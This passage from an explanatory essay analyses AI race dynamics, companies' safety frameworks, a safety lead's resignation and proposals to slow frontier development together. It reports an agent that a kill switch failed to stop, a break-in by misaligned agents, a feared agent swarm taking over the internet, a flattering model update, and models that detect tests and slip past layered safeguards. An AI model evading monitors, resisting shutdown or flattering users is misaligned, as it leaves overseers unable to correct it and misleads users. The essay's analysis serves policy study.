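In the model, the danger also rises when there are more teams, or when teams hate to see each other win. Real leads seem to be short. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that America's leading AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. For that reason, he called his company's six-week training delay "very substantial".

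Both models leave out several things that affect real decisions:

- **Reputation.** Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then take more interest in the practice. If he is right, waiting can bring in staff, though this is his own account of his own company.
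- **Liability.** Courts can impose something like the penalty in the game, but only after the harm, and a company cannot pay more than it owns.
- **Investors.** They can push either way. Some doubted that adult mode was worth the damage to OpenAI's reputation, while others have paid for rapid growth.
- **Customers.** A business that relies on a model may prefer a late release to an unreliable one. People who wanted to undress strangers with Grok preferred the tool without safeguards.

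The models also differ from reality in who gets hurt. In *To regulate or not* (2019), another model of an AI race, the risk falls on the developers that ignore safety, which gives them a selfish reason to be careful. Harm to the women and children in Grok's images would not count in either company's payoffs.

### Competition in written policies

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has had a clause about competitors since April 2025. If another company releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that type of capability. It sets itself four conditions:

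1. It must rigorously confirm that the rival has done this.
2. It must judge that lowering the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
3. It must publicly acknowledge the change.
4. It must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

OpenAI reasons that a rival's careless release raises the risk for everyone and limits what OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. If criminals can get the same help elsewhere, OpenAI's refusals mainly inconvenience honest users.

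The fourth condition stops two companies with this clause from undercutting each other's safeguards, but it ties the standard to the least careful company. If a rival's safeguards blocked 40 per cent of harmful requests, OpenAI could cut its own rate from 90 to 45 per cent and still meet the condition. Only the second condition would prevent this, and OpenAI itself would judge whether it was met. A second poorly protected model can still add to the danger because it may be cheaper, more capable or already more widely used.

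Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer pauses alone, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on the most advanced models.

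*Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky 2024) gives a more general defence of changing such policies. Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, compares companies' early safety commitments to the first rough version of a product. Companies try them and fix the problems they notice, rather than wait for a mature science of AI risk, which could take decades. He suggests that critics check whether a company keeps revising its framework and resolves the questions it has listed as open. Anthropic's change fits this defence only in part, because dropping a rule that rivals didn't adopt doesn't reflect new knowledge about risk, as it would if the rule had turned out to measure the wrong thing.

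A promise to pause only with a significant lead also has the least effect when the race is close, which is when "Racing to the Precipice" predicts the deepest cuts to safety. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) similarly argued in September that Amodei shared Jacob Coxon's diagnosis of the danger but committed Anthropic only to letting outsiders check its work, and made any real slowdown depend on others. Anthropic has since partly addressed this criticism by unilaterally delaying its next model's pre-training. But Amodei presents such measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, so Anthropic can drop them when a rival pulls ahead.

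### The case for releasing early

Some people would want early releases even without competition, partly because real use reveals failures that tests miss. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a published conversation between AI researchers Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan, Cotra sums up the argument that developers have to try systems such as self-driving cars and travel-booking agents in real conditions so that the systems can learn from their failures. She adds that people may be reluctant to be the guinea pigs.

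The other reason not to wait is that delay harms people who would have benefited in the meantime. In *AI progress and recommendations*, OpenAI expects AI to help people understand their health, speed up drug development and give more students personalised teaching. Amodei wants to slow down, but he also takes this harm seriously. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

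This second argument is much stronger for some features than for others. A three-month delay to a tool that helps doctors spot a rare illness could lead to deaths, but few adults would suffer much from waiting that long for erotica. The argument also supports releasing the useful part of a model first and holding back the dangerous part, as Anthropic did with Fable and Mythos.

### David Robinson's objection

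David Robinson left OpenAI in autumn 2026 after three and a half years and explained why in The Atlantic. He had led the drafting of the company's Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants*.

Robinson wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", but that the inevitable errors have worse consequences as AI becomes more capable. Drudge Retort's *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, which reproduces part of a Bloomberg article, quotes him as asking for "something much closer to perfection the first time". Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* summarizes his view that fixing problems only as they emerge effectively guarantees failures. His examples include the Hugging Face break-in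 and a later incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent.

A former OpenAI employee wants AI labs to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* quotes him on the "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" that are meant to keep a single human error from causing a disaster. He describes his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people at a company that rushes from launch to launch, and he doesn't accuse them of bad faith.

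OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, improving live monitoring and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*). Its pauses in training that summer and autumn partly support this answer, but several of them followed an incident, which is the pattern Robinson complained about.

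### Reversible and irreversible harms

OpenAI's approach works best when a company can notice a failure quickly and undo it. For example, OpenAI reversed the flattering GPT-4o update within days. Some users may still have acted on bad advice in the meantime, but waiting for perfection would have been a slow way to catch a fault nobody was measuring. A staged rollout would have reduced the risk to users further.

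Learning from each launch fails when the first serious error can't be undone. Suppose each launch carries a 1 per cent chance of an irreversible disaster. Over 12 launches, the number Robinson worked on, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 11 per cent. The company would learn nothing useful from 12 successful launches, because it would also expect 12 successes if the risk were zero. If a launch did cause a disaster, the company would learn about the risk only after the harm was permanent.

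Many harms fall between the two. OpenAI can withdraw a feature in an hour, but it can't reverse a death linked to that feature. A company therefore has to ask what it could undo after each possible failure, as well as whether it could switch the product off.

One difficulty with Robinson's proposal is that the safeguards may not fail independently. If they did, three safeguards that each miss one dangerous action in 100 would together miss one in a million. But a model that recognises when people are watching could get past all three in the same way. If that happened once in 1,000 dangerous actions, the three together would miss about one in 1,000, and a fourth safeguard of the same kind would hardly help. Robinson himself warns that models are getting better at detecting tests.

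Nuclear engineers and airlines also learned much of their rigour from accidents, as Tom's Hardware points out. They can now plan carefully because they know so much about how reactors and aircraft fail. AI developers know much less about their models, so they can copy the redundancy and slow planning more easily than they can justify the same confidence. This weakens Robinson's claim that other industries already know how to do it. But it doesn't justify trial and error when harms are irreversible, because not knowing how a system fails is a reason to wait.

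To prevent something like the Hugging Face break-in, companies would have to apply Robinson's standard to training and testing as well as to launches.

### Proposals to wait together

Robinson's kind of care takes time, and a company that spends that time alone may fall behind its competitors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed that companies slow down together. He said he had changed his mind because AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and because the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

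His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading AI company gives outside evaluators much the same access as employees. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

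The first step matters to the game because companies can keep an agreement to wait only if each can check that the others are waiting. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes an extra year or two to study them could greatly reduce the risk. This partly answers the case for early release, since researchers can learn from existing models without releasing stronger ones.

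American competition law makes it hard for AI companies to agree to slow down, because such a deal looks much like a cartel's agreement to produce less. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could treat the deal as an illegal restriction of output or innovation under the Sherman Act, and that existing exemptions for joint research only partly protect it. Anthropic already works with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a shared scale for the severity of jailbreaks, according to Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill*. Agreeing on a severity scale is legally much safer than agreeing on when to release a product.

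In his second essay, from 30 November, Amodei asks Congress to make the limits compulsory. A leading company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor, except for safety work. An agency could extend the wait. It could also block the training or release of a model that passes a capability threshold without matching safety improvements. Diario TI notes that the essay proposes no values for the thresholds. Amodei argues that voluntary promises are not enough because one company that refuses to comply could endanger the public.

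In the meantime, Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The company will delay pre-training beyond January if its safeguards have not improved enough. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until it can better detect misuse.

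### Common limits based on perplexity

In September, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at top speed for much longer, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. On 22 November, in "Perplexity and Intelligence", he proposed common limits that companies would not cross until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

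Perplexity is calculated by averaging the natural logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next, reversing the sign, and raising *e* to that power. A model that gives every correct piece a probability of one-eighth has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better predictions.

Besides the difficulty of comparing companies, Pachocki lists two problems that affect where to set a limit. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about, so nobody can tell directly from the number whether a model has a dangerous skill. It also has a minimum, because no model can predict text perfectly, but nobody knows what that minimum is. Near it, small improvements may bring large gains in ability, as Mint's *Explained* relays, so a limit that looks cautious could take effect too late.

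Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. But the proposal does not specify what companies would have to achieve, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

OpenAI published years of its own perplexity data with the proposal. Shared data would let companies see whether a rival had crossed the limit. But if "Racing to the Precipice" is right, companies that know exactly how close the race is will cut safety further unless a limit restrains them. Publishing the data before anyone has agreed on a limit could make the race more dangerous. The effect is probably small, because rivals can already judge each other's progress from released models.

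### Who opposes a common slowdown

Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia supplies most of the chips for training these models, called Amodei's concerns a "distraction". He said that if the experiments had become unsafe, "we have to shut the labs down", and pointed out that companies can face civil and criminal liability for rogue agents. Nvidia profits from fast development, but that doesn't make Huang's argument wrong. Liability is the kind of penalty that reverses the outcome of the two-company game, and it doesn't require competitors to agree.

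Liability works best when victims can prove who harmed them and the company can pay. It does too little to deter a company from risking a disaster that would cost more than the company is worth, and payment can't undo irreversible harm. Amodei wants to keep liability and add regulation. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi agrees with him on this but is unconvinced by his claim that Anthropic can build advanced AI safely and would stop if it couldn't.

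Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and said Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Such delays show that competition doesn't always force a company to release, but not that a company would wait six months, or wait at all if a rival were about to take its customers.

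Other critics suspect Amodei's motives. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that such rules would burden newcomers and protect established companies such as Anthropic. Amodei would apply the law only to companies at the frontier, so most start-ups would be exempt, but a newcomer that reached the frontier would face the full burden. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects that the plan gives officials great power over AI without explaining who would control the officials.

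Even supporters of a slowdown may mean different things by it. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but later added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would not address Dario Amodei's worry about what models do inside the companies.

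Agreement between governments looks further off. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

### What binds anyone

None of the proposals for waiting together was legally binding at the start of December 2026:

| Measure | Who has accepted it | What happens to a company that ignores it |
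|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators with access like employees' | Anthropic and OpenAI, on different terms | Mainly bad publicity |
| A 14-day wait before a new model helps to improve later ones | Anthropic, as an experiment | Nothing; Anthropic can end it |
| A legal wait of 60 to 90 days | Nobody, because Congress would have to pass a law | Nothing yet |
| Common limits based on perplexity | OpenAI's leaders support the idea | Nothing; the proposal names no enforcer |
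| White House Accord | Six companies | Nothing in law; Trump called it "morally binding" |

Companies' own safety frameworks have somewhat more force, because California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. But the companies write these frameworks themselves, and thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a separate one for SB 53 while keeping its Responsible Scaling Policy. A company can therefore make a cautious promise in one document and leave it out of the legally binding one.

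A federal law could impose the penalty from the two-company game, at least on American companies. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* says such a law may have a better chance of passing when Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but Trump could still veto it.
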